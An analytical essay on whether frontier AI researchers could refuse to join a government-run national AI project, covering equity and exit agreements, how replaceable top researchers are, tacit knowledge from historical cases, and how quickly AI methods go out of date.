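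For several years OpenAI could put stronger pressure on departing employees, who risked losing vested equity if they refused to sign its exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of his life and from revealing that the agreement existed. He expected to lose vested equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

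Kelsey Piper of Vox described the agreement on May 17, days after two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed".

On May 22 Vox published the documents. Termination letters gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units, and at least one person had only seven days to accept the exit agreement. The incorporation papers of the company that managed the equity gave OpenAI broad power to cancel units or exclude their owners from share sales. Altman's signature on those papers, dated April 2023, is hard to reconcile with his statement, although executives sometimes sign long documents without studying every clause.

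OpenAI backed down on May 23, telling former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements unless those were mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had limited former employees to $2 million in some share sales while letting current staff sell up to $10 million, and that it had agreed to treat both groups equally.

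The threat worked partly because OpenAI was private. Its former staff could hardly sell their units without its cooperation, but a former Anthropic employee can now sell through any broker once the limits expire. SpaceX had comparable terms before its listing. According to TechCrunch, the company could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, and could pay nothing for them if it had fired that person for cause. Such rights normally end when a company lists.

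Some states still allow similar terms. In *LKQ v. Rutledge* (2024), Delaware's highest court said that its courts should generally enforce agreements that require former employees who join a competitor to forfeit stock and repay money from selling it. California has rejected this approach since 1965, when its supreme court ruled that an employer could not cut off a retired salesman's pension for going to work for a rival. A national project that moved staff out of California could therefore use their shares to discourage them from joining competitors, even where a court would not enforce a noncompete.

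### What a takeover would do to the shares

If the government bought a lab outright, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation", normally the market value on the day of the taking. For Anthropic that would start from the share price, which already reflects the earnings investors expect, so an employee who expected the stock to rise tenfold would get nothing extra. Talk of nationalization might lower the price before the taking, but in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) the Supreme Court said that courts should disregard losses caused by the expected taking once the government has committed to it.

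A bailout could cost shareholders more. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A large shareholder sued, and the trial judge ruled that the government had acted illegally but awarded no damages, because without the loan the shares would probably have been worthless. An appeals court later threw out the claim. jhallard's scenario ends in a bailout, so the lab's employees could also lose much of their stake without compensation.

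Unvested shares would be a harder problem, since their holders have not yet earned them. The government could cancel them, pay for them at once, or convert them to cash paid on the original vesting dates. Cancellation or immediate payment would remove the main financial reason to stay, and immediate payment would also give newer staff enough money to leave. Only delayed cash would preserve that incentive, which is why private buyers often use it. The government would then be paying some researchers millions of dollars a year.

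Federal pay rules would make it difficult for a national project to match what AI companies pay researchers. Salaries on the main civil service scale stop just below $200,000. A contractor consortium would have more freedom, because the law caps only the pay that the government reimburses, at roughly $670,000 per employee in 2025, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Political pressure might limit pay further. In 2009, after AIG paid $165 million in retention bonuses, the House voted to tax such payments at 90%. The Senate did not pass the bill, but the Treasury sharply cut cash pay for top staff at AIG and six other rescued companies. Most of them stayed, but few banks or carmakers were hiring during that recession, whereas AI companies compete fiercely for researchers.

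### Two researchers who resign on January 1, 2027

Both of these researchers are invented. The first joined a lab on April 1, 2026, with a $500,000 signing bonus and a grant, now worth $12 million, that vests monthly over four years with no first-year wait. The second joined in the lab's early days and has $60 million in vested shares, $10 million in unvested shares, and $40 million in cash left from share sales after tax.

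The table assumes that the recent recruit can sell all their vested shares, pays half the proceeds in tax and has no other savings. It also assumes that someone who retires young can spend 3% of their money each year. The 4% rule comes from research on 30-year retirements, and a person who retires at 35 needs their money to last longer than that.

| | Recent recruit | Early employee |
|---|---|---|
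| Vested shares kept | $2.25 million | $60 million |
| Unvested shares lost | $9.75 million | $10 million |
| Signing bonus repaid | $312,500 | None |
| Total forfeited | About $10.1 million | $10 million |
| Cash after tax and repayment | About $810,000 | $40 million |
| Yearly spending without work | About $24,000 | $1.2 million |

The recruit and the early employee forfeit almost the same amount, but the recruit gives up most of what they have and cannot retire. Staying until the last shares vested would add perhaps $150,000 to the early employee's yearly budget of $1.2 million. That budget excludes the vested shares, so the early employee could afford to leave even if those shares became worthless.

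A rival lab would probably replace much of the recruit's lost grant to hire them, but a university could not. If the government bought the lab and canceled unvested shares, the recruit would lose the $9.75 million whether they stayed or left. If it paid for the shares immediately, the recruit would have about $5.7 million after tax and could live on $170,000 a year.

### What people have done after leaving

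Leopold Aschenbrenner's career after OpenAI shows how someone without a fortune from lab equity can leave AI research and still profit from understanding it. He has said that he gave up almost $1 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms after his dismissal. In June 2024 he started a hedge fund named after his manifesto, with backers including the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund, which held almost all of his own money, bought shares in chip, power and data center companies and bet against industries that AI might hurt. By October 2025 it managed over $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…*.

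His fund may have since run into trouble. In July 2026 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn ran a headline saying that a former OpenAI employee's AI fund had gone from a 439% gain for the year to urgently seeking money. The headline did not name the employee, but the description fits Aschenbrenner. A refuser who put wealth from a lab into AI stocks would run a similar risk, because a government takeover might lower the price of all those stocks at once.

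Investing requires no training cluster or clearance, but former insiders risk being accused of insider trading. In 2024 a jury found a drug company employee liable for it after he used confidential news about his own employer to buy options in a similar company. A researcher who knew that a lab's next model had failed could face the same accusation for betting against the lab's chip supplier.

Others who left AI labs have used their money or reputation to influence the field from outside. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in 2025 to start an investment firm that he said would support AI safety research. Miles Brundage left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. Several of the richest people to leave, including Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, founded AI companies instead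 of retiring.

### Whether wealth makes refusal cheap

Refusing clearly costs early employees little money. jhallard thinks the researchers who matter most to a lab's progress tend to be in this position, with the most options and the least financial pressure to stay. But jhallard notes that newer staff have different motives, and Anthropic has reportedly worried about recruits who care more about money than its mission. Newer staff also have the most unvested shares to lose, so a project could probably keep more of them by honoring their grants.

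However, rich people often keep working. In a study of Swedish lottery players, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize. At that rate, someone with a $40 million fortune would earn about $400,000 less a year, which could be a researcher's whole salary. But almost all of the prizes were far smaller, so the comparison is rough. Evidence from companies that list their shares is closer to the labs' situation. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Bernstein compared technology companies that completed a stock listing with others that filed for one and withdrew. Inventors at the listed companies were 18% more likely to leave. That is a noticeable increase but not a mass departure, and some of it may reflect changes in management rather than new wealth.

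People who stay at a lab after making $40 million presumably stay for the work. If a national project had the only large computing clusters, they would lose that work by refusing to join, and their savings could not buy a replacement. But the government would struggle to recruit them with money if they disliked the project's purpose.

Researchers can also refuse without being wealthy. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's money to keep his freedom to criticize OpenAI, while many colleagues with much larger stakes stayed. Savings probably affect how long a researcher can hold out more than whether they refuse. A researcher with $40 million could wait years for the project to change or end, while one with $810,000 would probably need a job within a few years and might have to accept one from a contractor that worked for the project.

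## How few people hold frontier AI expertise

A rich researcher's refusal would do lasting damage to a national project only if nobody else could do the job. Estimates of how many people are that hard to replace range from a handful to several thousand, largely because they measure different things.

### What each estimate counts

The phrase "a few hundred" comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), who uses it for two different groups. He writes that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, have "situational awareness", meaning that they grasp how far AI is about to go. This is a count of people who share his forecast. He also describes a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. That number is a guess at how many people a project would recruit, and he does not claim that the project would fail without any one of them.

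jhallard's figure of 200 comes from a comparison. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks when the government squeezes it, jhallard writes, while one that depends on 15 executives overseeing automated research is much easier to control. Both numbers are illustrations. Elsewhere in the same essay, a handful of people separate a leading lab from a middling one, and 50 might be left once AI has taken over everyone else's work. The 200 are also the staff of one lab, so four leading labs would have about 800 between them.

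Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people, but many of them do no research. Outsiders can't easily pick out the researchers, because OpenAI and Anthropic give both researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff".

Author lists come closer to counting the people who build a model, but they have become less selective. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 31 authors. The GPT-4 report of 2023 has about 280, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000. Some lists separate a core group from the rest. DeepSeek credited about 200 people for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and named 18 of them as core contributors. OpenAI listed 21 "foundational" contributors to o1, its first reasoning model. So perhaps twenty people lead a major advance, with a couple of hundred others doing work it depends on. But the lists leave out other people who might have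 been able to make the same advance.

### Measured concentration

Studies of science as a whole find that a small minority of scientists gets much of the credit. *Global Citation Inequality Is on the Rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) examined about four million scientists and found that the most-cited 1% received 21% of all citations in 2015, up from 14% in 2000. Citations are a poor guide to expertise at frontier labs, which keep many of their best methods secret. A much-cited scientist may also be replaceable.

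Deaths are a better test of how much losing a top researcher matters. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover, though their research continued. A frontier lab might suffer more, because people training a single model depend on one another more closely than biologists in separate laboratories do.

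*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares German and Austrian science departments that lost staff to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing a tenth of its scientists cut a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its buildings, and only the loss of scientists did lasting harm. This supports jhallard's view that a government could seize a lab's data centers and still lose the people who made it productive.

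DeepSeek is the best evidence that frontier AI expertise is not confined to a small American circle. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions, often briefly. Around thirty people worked on all five papers. However, DeepSeek could draw on published American research, and a classified project would publish nothing. Chinese labs also still trail. In late October 2026, the best open-weight model, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, against 58 for the leading model.

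### What Meta's recruits achieved

Meta's hiring in 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a company can buy its way to the frontier. Its Llama 4 models disappointed that April, and in the summer Mark Zuckerberg created a new group under Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on very large pay packages.

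Meta had little to show for this until April 2026, when it released Muse Spark. The company kept the model small to test its new architecture and training method before scaling them up, according to Fortune (2026). In July an updated version ranked sixth on Text Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them (*Meta Sparks A Price War*). On September 2, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Meta's Muse Wonder Full (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). jhallard had used Meta as an example of expensive talent that could not deliver, but that example was out of date within months.

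Meta's position then slipped. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index on October 27 with new and harder tests, so earlier and later scores are not comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new version. Muse Wonder, the model Meta sells to developers, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Wonder Full, which Meta offers through its coding subscription, may do better.

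Meta got close to the frontier about fifteen months after it began hiring, but has not clearly stayed there. It is hard to say how much the recruits contributed, because Meta was also investing more than $100 billion in AI (Witman 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). But Meta already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when Llama 4 disappointed, so the recruits probably mattered.

At least five of the 21 foundational contributors to OpenAI's o1 joined Meta in the summer of 2025, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind the leader when the new index began. OpenAI had been through a similar loss before. The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors, and by the end of 2021 at least eight of them had gone to Anthropic, including the first-named author, Tom Brown. OpenAI still released GPT-4 in 2023, but the departures had created its strongest competitor. A national project might likewise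 be harmed less by losing researchers than by where they go.

### Google DeepMind after its departures

Google lost more senior people in 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced their departures within 48 hours of each other, and Google's shares fell more than 5% (Kahn, 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*). On August 5, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left to found a startup called Discovery Loop. The same day, Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab and its next model, Gemini 4 (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's three technical co-leads, so the program lost all of them within seven weeks.

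Google was already struggling before they left. Kahn reported in June that its models no longer held the top leaderboard places, and 凤凰网 reported that Google had postponed Gemini 4 twice by mid-August.

Google's results then improved sharply. On September 30, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the old index, matching GPT-6 Astra and beating Google's previous model of that class by 23 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the new index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On November 18, Gemini 4 Neon came third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

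These results are weak evidence against the idea that three or four departures are enough to cripple a lab. Gemini 4 was well under way before August, so the people who left had probably made many of the decisions behind it. Google showed only that the remaining staff could finish the model and keep improving it. The separation was also friendlier than a refusal would be. According to 凤凰网, Google's parent company invested in Discovery Loop and Google's cloud business supplies its computing power. The founders may therefore still be willing to answer former colleagues' questions.

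### Why headcount misleads

Researchers specialize, so a project could have 300 of them and still lack someone who knows how to keep a very large training run stable. The number of people who can do each job therefore matters more than the total. A single lab might have one or two people for a given job. A project that merged several labs would usually have several, an advantage that jhallard's story of one coerced company leaves out.

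Merging would not guarantee that the candidates worked well together. jhallard compares labs to professional sports teams, in which particular combinations of people succeed for reasons nobody can fully explain. Meta's slow start fits that comparison. Researchers also move so often that teams are always changing. Luke Metz went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab, back to OpenAI, and in August 2026 to Meta (Fried (2026), *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Two weeks later Andrew Tulloch was leaving Meta, having stayed until the Muse launch was complete (Albergotti (2026), *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*).

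Exclusive knowledge of a method can also be short-lived, because rivals keep finding the same methods. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1 in 2024. On the same day in January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a way to train models to reason, helped by knowing that it could be done. Secret government work can be rediscovered too. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented a form of encryption that the agency kept secret. Four years later, three researchers at MIT published essentially the same system.

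However, rediscovering a method does not replace having someone who knows why last month's training run failed. That knowledge is specific to one lab's systems, and a newcomer has to learn it there.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a project needs ten specialists, each of whom does a job nobody else can do, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten join is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So although only one person refuses on average, the project has about a 65% chance of starting with at least one essential job unfilled.

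The 10% refusal rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If each specialist has a 2% chance of refusing, the project keeps all ten 82% of the time. At 30%, it almost never does. The table keeps the refusal rate at 10% and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the project has everyone it needs |
|---|---|
| Ten people decide independently | 35% |
| The project can manage without any one of them | 74% |
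| Five pairs, each deciding together | 59% |
| Two teams of five, each deciding together | 81% |
| All ten decide together | 90% |
| Two people can do each job, and all decide independently | 90% |
| Two people can do each job, but each pair decides together | 35% |

When people decide in groups, the project is more likely to keep everyone, but it loses more people when anyone leaves. With two teams of five, there is an 18% chance of losing exactly one team and a 1% chance of losing both. AI researchers tend to leave in groups. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, and Discovery Loop's four founders left Google at the same time. Vinyals wrote that Dean, who had brought him to Google 13 years earlier, was now challenging him to take the next leap.

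Having a second person who can do each job helps more than anything else in the table, as long as the two decide independently. A job then stays empty only if both refuse, which happens 1% of the time. With three people for each job, the chance of filling all ten rises to 99%. But people who can replace each other are often close colleagues with similar views, and the same event could lead them all to refuse. If the government announced that the project would sabotage Chinese labs, for example, the backups might refuse too.

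The same calculation casts doubt on jhallard's figure of 200. If a lab needed every one of 200 people to function, and each had a 1% chance of leaving in a given year, it would have only a 13% chance of keeping them all that year. Leading labs lose senior researchers at a higher rate than that and continue to release strong models. So most of these people must be replaceable, and a refusal would usually delay a project by weeks or months while somebody else learned the job. Several such delays at once might still badly hurt a project racing a rival.

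### How to find out

The next full generation of Gemini will be the clearest public test of whether a frontier lab can replace its technical leaders, because Google will have to design it without Dean, Vinyals or Shazeer. If it keeps pace with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even leaders like these are replaceable at a company with Google's money and staff. Safe Superintelligence, which lists 33 staff, will test whether a few dozen people with enough compute can do what larger labs do. If its first model is close to the frontier, they can, and a similar number of researchers refusing to join a national project could matter a great deal.

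The labs could learn more from their own records. Resignations are a biased sample because people often leave when a lab is already in trouble, as Google was, but parental leave and illness have little to do with how well work on a model is going. A lab could compare how quickly a team solved problems before, during and after such an absence, much as Azoulay and colleagues did with deaths.

A lab could hand a large training run to the deputies for a month and forbid them to call their bosses. Any question they couldn't answer would point to a job that only one person could do. A government planning a national project would want a list of those jobs before asking anyone to sign a secrecy agreement. A researcher would want the same list when deciding whether refusing would make a difference.

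## How long a departing researcher's knowledge stays useful

A specialist whom nobody can replace today may be easy to replace in a year, because AI methods go out of date quickly. But some of what a researcher knows stays useful much longer. It consists of ideas they could easily explain to a colleague in conversation and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down.

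### What fits into a ten-minute conversation

Harris and Harris's interviewees described ten-minute tips, any one of which could make training ten times more efficient. In Harris and Harris's hypothetical example, a model that cost $10 billion to build with public methods, including the data center, might cost a rival with stolen insights $1 billion. They also give a real example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, and say three simple techniques made its use of compute more than ten times as efficient.

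That example supports a weaker claim, because DeepSeek needed three techniques to get there. But some insights have been both short and very valuable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the causes of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes most of it to two changes. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other, which an expert could explain in a minute, was the 2022 discovery that labs had been training models that were too large on too little text.

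The listener also needs a lot of compute to use the knowledge. In small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, because the most important changes help mainly at large scale. Anson Ho cautions in the Epoch AI essay that the team extrapolated this result far beyond the size of its own experiments. If the result holds, a former lab researcher who described a large-scale method to a professor with four GPUs would reveal little that the professor could use. A rival with a large cluster could save billions of dollars from the same ten-minute conversation.

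### Laser builders and bomb designers

An expert can use a brief explanation because they already have the skill to act on it. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes seven British laboratories that lacked that skill when they tried to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory had kept the laser secret for two years before announcing it in 1970. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there.

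Some lasers failed because the wire from the capacitor to the electrode was too long, Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, too far from the electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Even the experts did not fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be made very precisely. A British group could not make them, but an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail with complete success. Copying could take much longer than it did with the laser. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of sapphire that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat, partly because they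 lacked tacit knowledge.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons technology could disappear if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors. Later builders would then have to do much of the work of invention again. According to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, American designers told them that a newcomer with a physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried and failed to put what he knew into a classified textbook.

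The early bomb programs fit this account. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Britain had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans and took five years to build its own bomb.

These figures exaggerate the difficulty of design, because both countries also had to make their own plutonium. MacKenzie concedes that simple bombs tolerate more error than modern ones, and that some designers had a motive to emphasize the role of their own judgment, since they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. In the 1960s, three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a bomb from unclassified sources at the request of the Livermore weapons laboratory, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They did not have to build it,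 though, and most of the Soviet and British difficulties came from building the bomb.

A national project that took over a lab's files could be in the position Livermore was in when it opened in 1952. Livermore's cleared staff could read Los Alamos's records, but their first test failed so badly that the tower holding the bomb was still standing afterward. The failure is consistent with jhallard's view that much of a lab's most valuable intellectual property is tacit and so can't be seized and handed to someone else. It does not prove that the records were useless, because Livermore had chosen to try a new design.

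### How the government forgot how to make Fogbank

Governments can also lose their own know-how. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76 submarine missile warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s and later closed the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. GAO auditors found that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, according to Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*.

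Engineers worked out a tentative process in March 2007, but the material failed its final tests. The agency made the problem a top priority that September and, about a year and $69 million later, found a method that worked, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. Los Alamos traced part of the trouble to modern cleaning, which removed an impurity found in the original ingredients. Workers in the 1980s had not known the impurity mattered, so better records might not have mentioned it.

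The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the Fogbank episode to bad management rather than a shortage of expertise. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) lends this view some support, since it found that the NNSA had a plan to address this risk and failed to carry it out. The NNSA says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. So a government with time and money can recover lost know-how, but this can take years.

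A national AI project would rarely need to recover old methods, because labs don't rebuild twenty-year-old models. Departures would do the most harm in the first months afterward, when a half-finished training run depended on decisions that only the people who left understood.

### Which parts of model training are tacit

Ho thinks most recent gains in efficiency have come from better data rather than better algorithms, and AI companies spend billions of dollars on data. A researcher who leaves without copying files might remember how the lab filtered its text or which exercises it gave its models, but a new employer would have to make or buy the data again.

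The tacit part is mostly judgment about experiments. jhallard describes labs betting on untested settings, trusting that trends from small runs will hold in large ones, and making critical decisions quickly on little more than a feeling. Weapons designers described much the same skill to MacKenzie and Spinardi, saying that experienced people had a feel for which parts of a computer simulation to trust. The designers developed it by comparing predictions with real tests. An AI researcher would presumably need to keep running large experiments to maintain this judgment, and few universities could support such experiments.

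This comparison is an inference, because nobody has yet studied AI labs as closely as Collins studied the laser builders. A useful study would test whether labs that hire from a rival reproduce its methods sooner than labs that only read about them.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals have often matched new AI methods within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI's o1 and probably used about a tenth as much compute, although Epoch AI's figure for o1 is a guess.

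A company that knows a method still has to do more work to match it. The new training run alone might take three months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that followers have to learn for themselves how to make a method work, as the laser builders did.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and others work out what it did and close the gap. These lags measure the ability of finished models, and the followers usually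 have less compute, so they may learn the methods sooner than the lags suggest.

All of these cases come from an industry that sells its models. Releasing a model shows rivals what is possible and lets them train their own models on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing that with Claude. A classified project would release nothing, so rivals would probably take longer to catch up. Someone who quit the project could know things that competitors couldn't learn any other way, while someone who refused to join would know only what the commercial labs knew before the project began.

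### What a year away costs

Estimates of how fast methods improve allow a rough calculation of how fast a researcher's knowledge ages. They measure the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses an efficiency gain of 3.22 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The figure comes from earlier work that tracked the price of running open models and adjusted for cheaper chips. An older study of 231 language models found that the compute needed for the first stage of training halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year.

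The true rate could be much higher. In February 2026 Epoch AI's Ho guessed about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, after allowing for the later stages of training that most studies leave out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, measured how quickly newer models matched the ability of older ones. Its highest estimate was 60-fold a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

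Suppose a researcher leaves a lab on January 1, 2027, knowing all of its methods, and learns nothing new afterward. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that the lab can train for $100 million in January 2028 would cost the researcher's new employer $300 million with the old methods. In January 2029, matching the lab's latest $100 million model would cost $900 million. The table shows the cost gap at other rates of improvement. Its last column assumes that the researcher also knows a secret insight that cuts costs tenfold, and shows how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same saving if nobody else discovered the insight.

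| Yearly gain | Handicap after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Time to match a tenfold insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 40 months |
| Threefold | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times | 25 months |
| Tenfold | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 12 months |
| Fiftyfold | 7.1 times | 50 times | 2,500 times | 7 months |

The calculation assumes that progress is steady, that it helps large and small training runs equally, and that each year's gains multiply those of the year before. The third assumption probably fails at the higher rates, because some improvements help only one generation of models, so the 2,500 is at best a rough figure.

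Most refusers would also keep learning. A researcher who read the latest papers and worked with open models would stay only as far behind as public methods are, however long they were away. A four-month lag behind the best secret methods would mean a handicap of about 1.4 times if methods improve threefold a year, and 2.2 times if they improve tenfold. The handicap would be larger if a classified project kept the best methods secret.

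### Whether a waiting period would protect secrets

Once a rival reaches the level the lab was at when a researcher left, the methods that researcher remembers lose most of their value for that rival. Based on the average Chinese lag, a six-month wait would be slightly too short and a year would usually be enough. British employers already impose waits of about this length through garden leave and noncompetes. But if secrecy doubled the lag, the wait would have to double too. Based on the table's last column, a single unusual insight could also outlast any reasonable wait.

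A more basic weakness of a waiting period is that it delays a researcher's next job without preventing them from talking to competitors in the meantime. A researcher could explain an insight to a competitor on the first day of the wait. Only trade secret or secrecy law would forbid this, and the conversation would be hard to detect. The wait would do more to delay the transfer of tacit skill, because a rival usually has to work alongside the person to learn it. But that skill would still be useful when the wait ended, as it was for Qian Xuesen, who led China's missile program after the US government kept him in California for five years.

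Some secrets stay useful even as AI methods change. A weakness in widely used encryption stays useful until people replace the encryption, and the layout of a guarded site stays useful until someone rebuilds it. A government would need lasting secrecy rules for these, but could cover most training methods with a shorter waiting period.

### Changing one's mind later

The same aging of knowledge would make refusal hard to reverse. Suppose a researcher refused in 2027 and wanted to join in 2029, after an election or an attack on the United States. New colleagues could explain the main methods within weeks, but the researcher's judgment about very large training runs would take longer to rebuild if they had not worked on one in those two years. The project might not want to wait, and it might already have trained someone else for the job.

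Each month away makes a researcher's return less valuable, so a government that expected refusers to come back in an emergency could be disappointed, and researchers who hoped their refusal would win better terms would have limited time to get them. If AI learns to do the work of the core researchers, which jhallard considers an open question, even tacit skill could lose its value within a few years.

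Joining would also be hard to reverse, because a researcher who quit would have up-to-date skills but would owe the government secrecy for life. An undecided researcher could best keep both options open by working at a company that still trained large models, if any remained outside the project.
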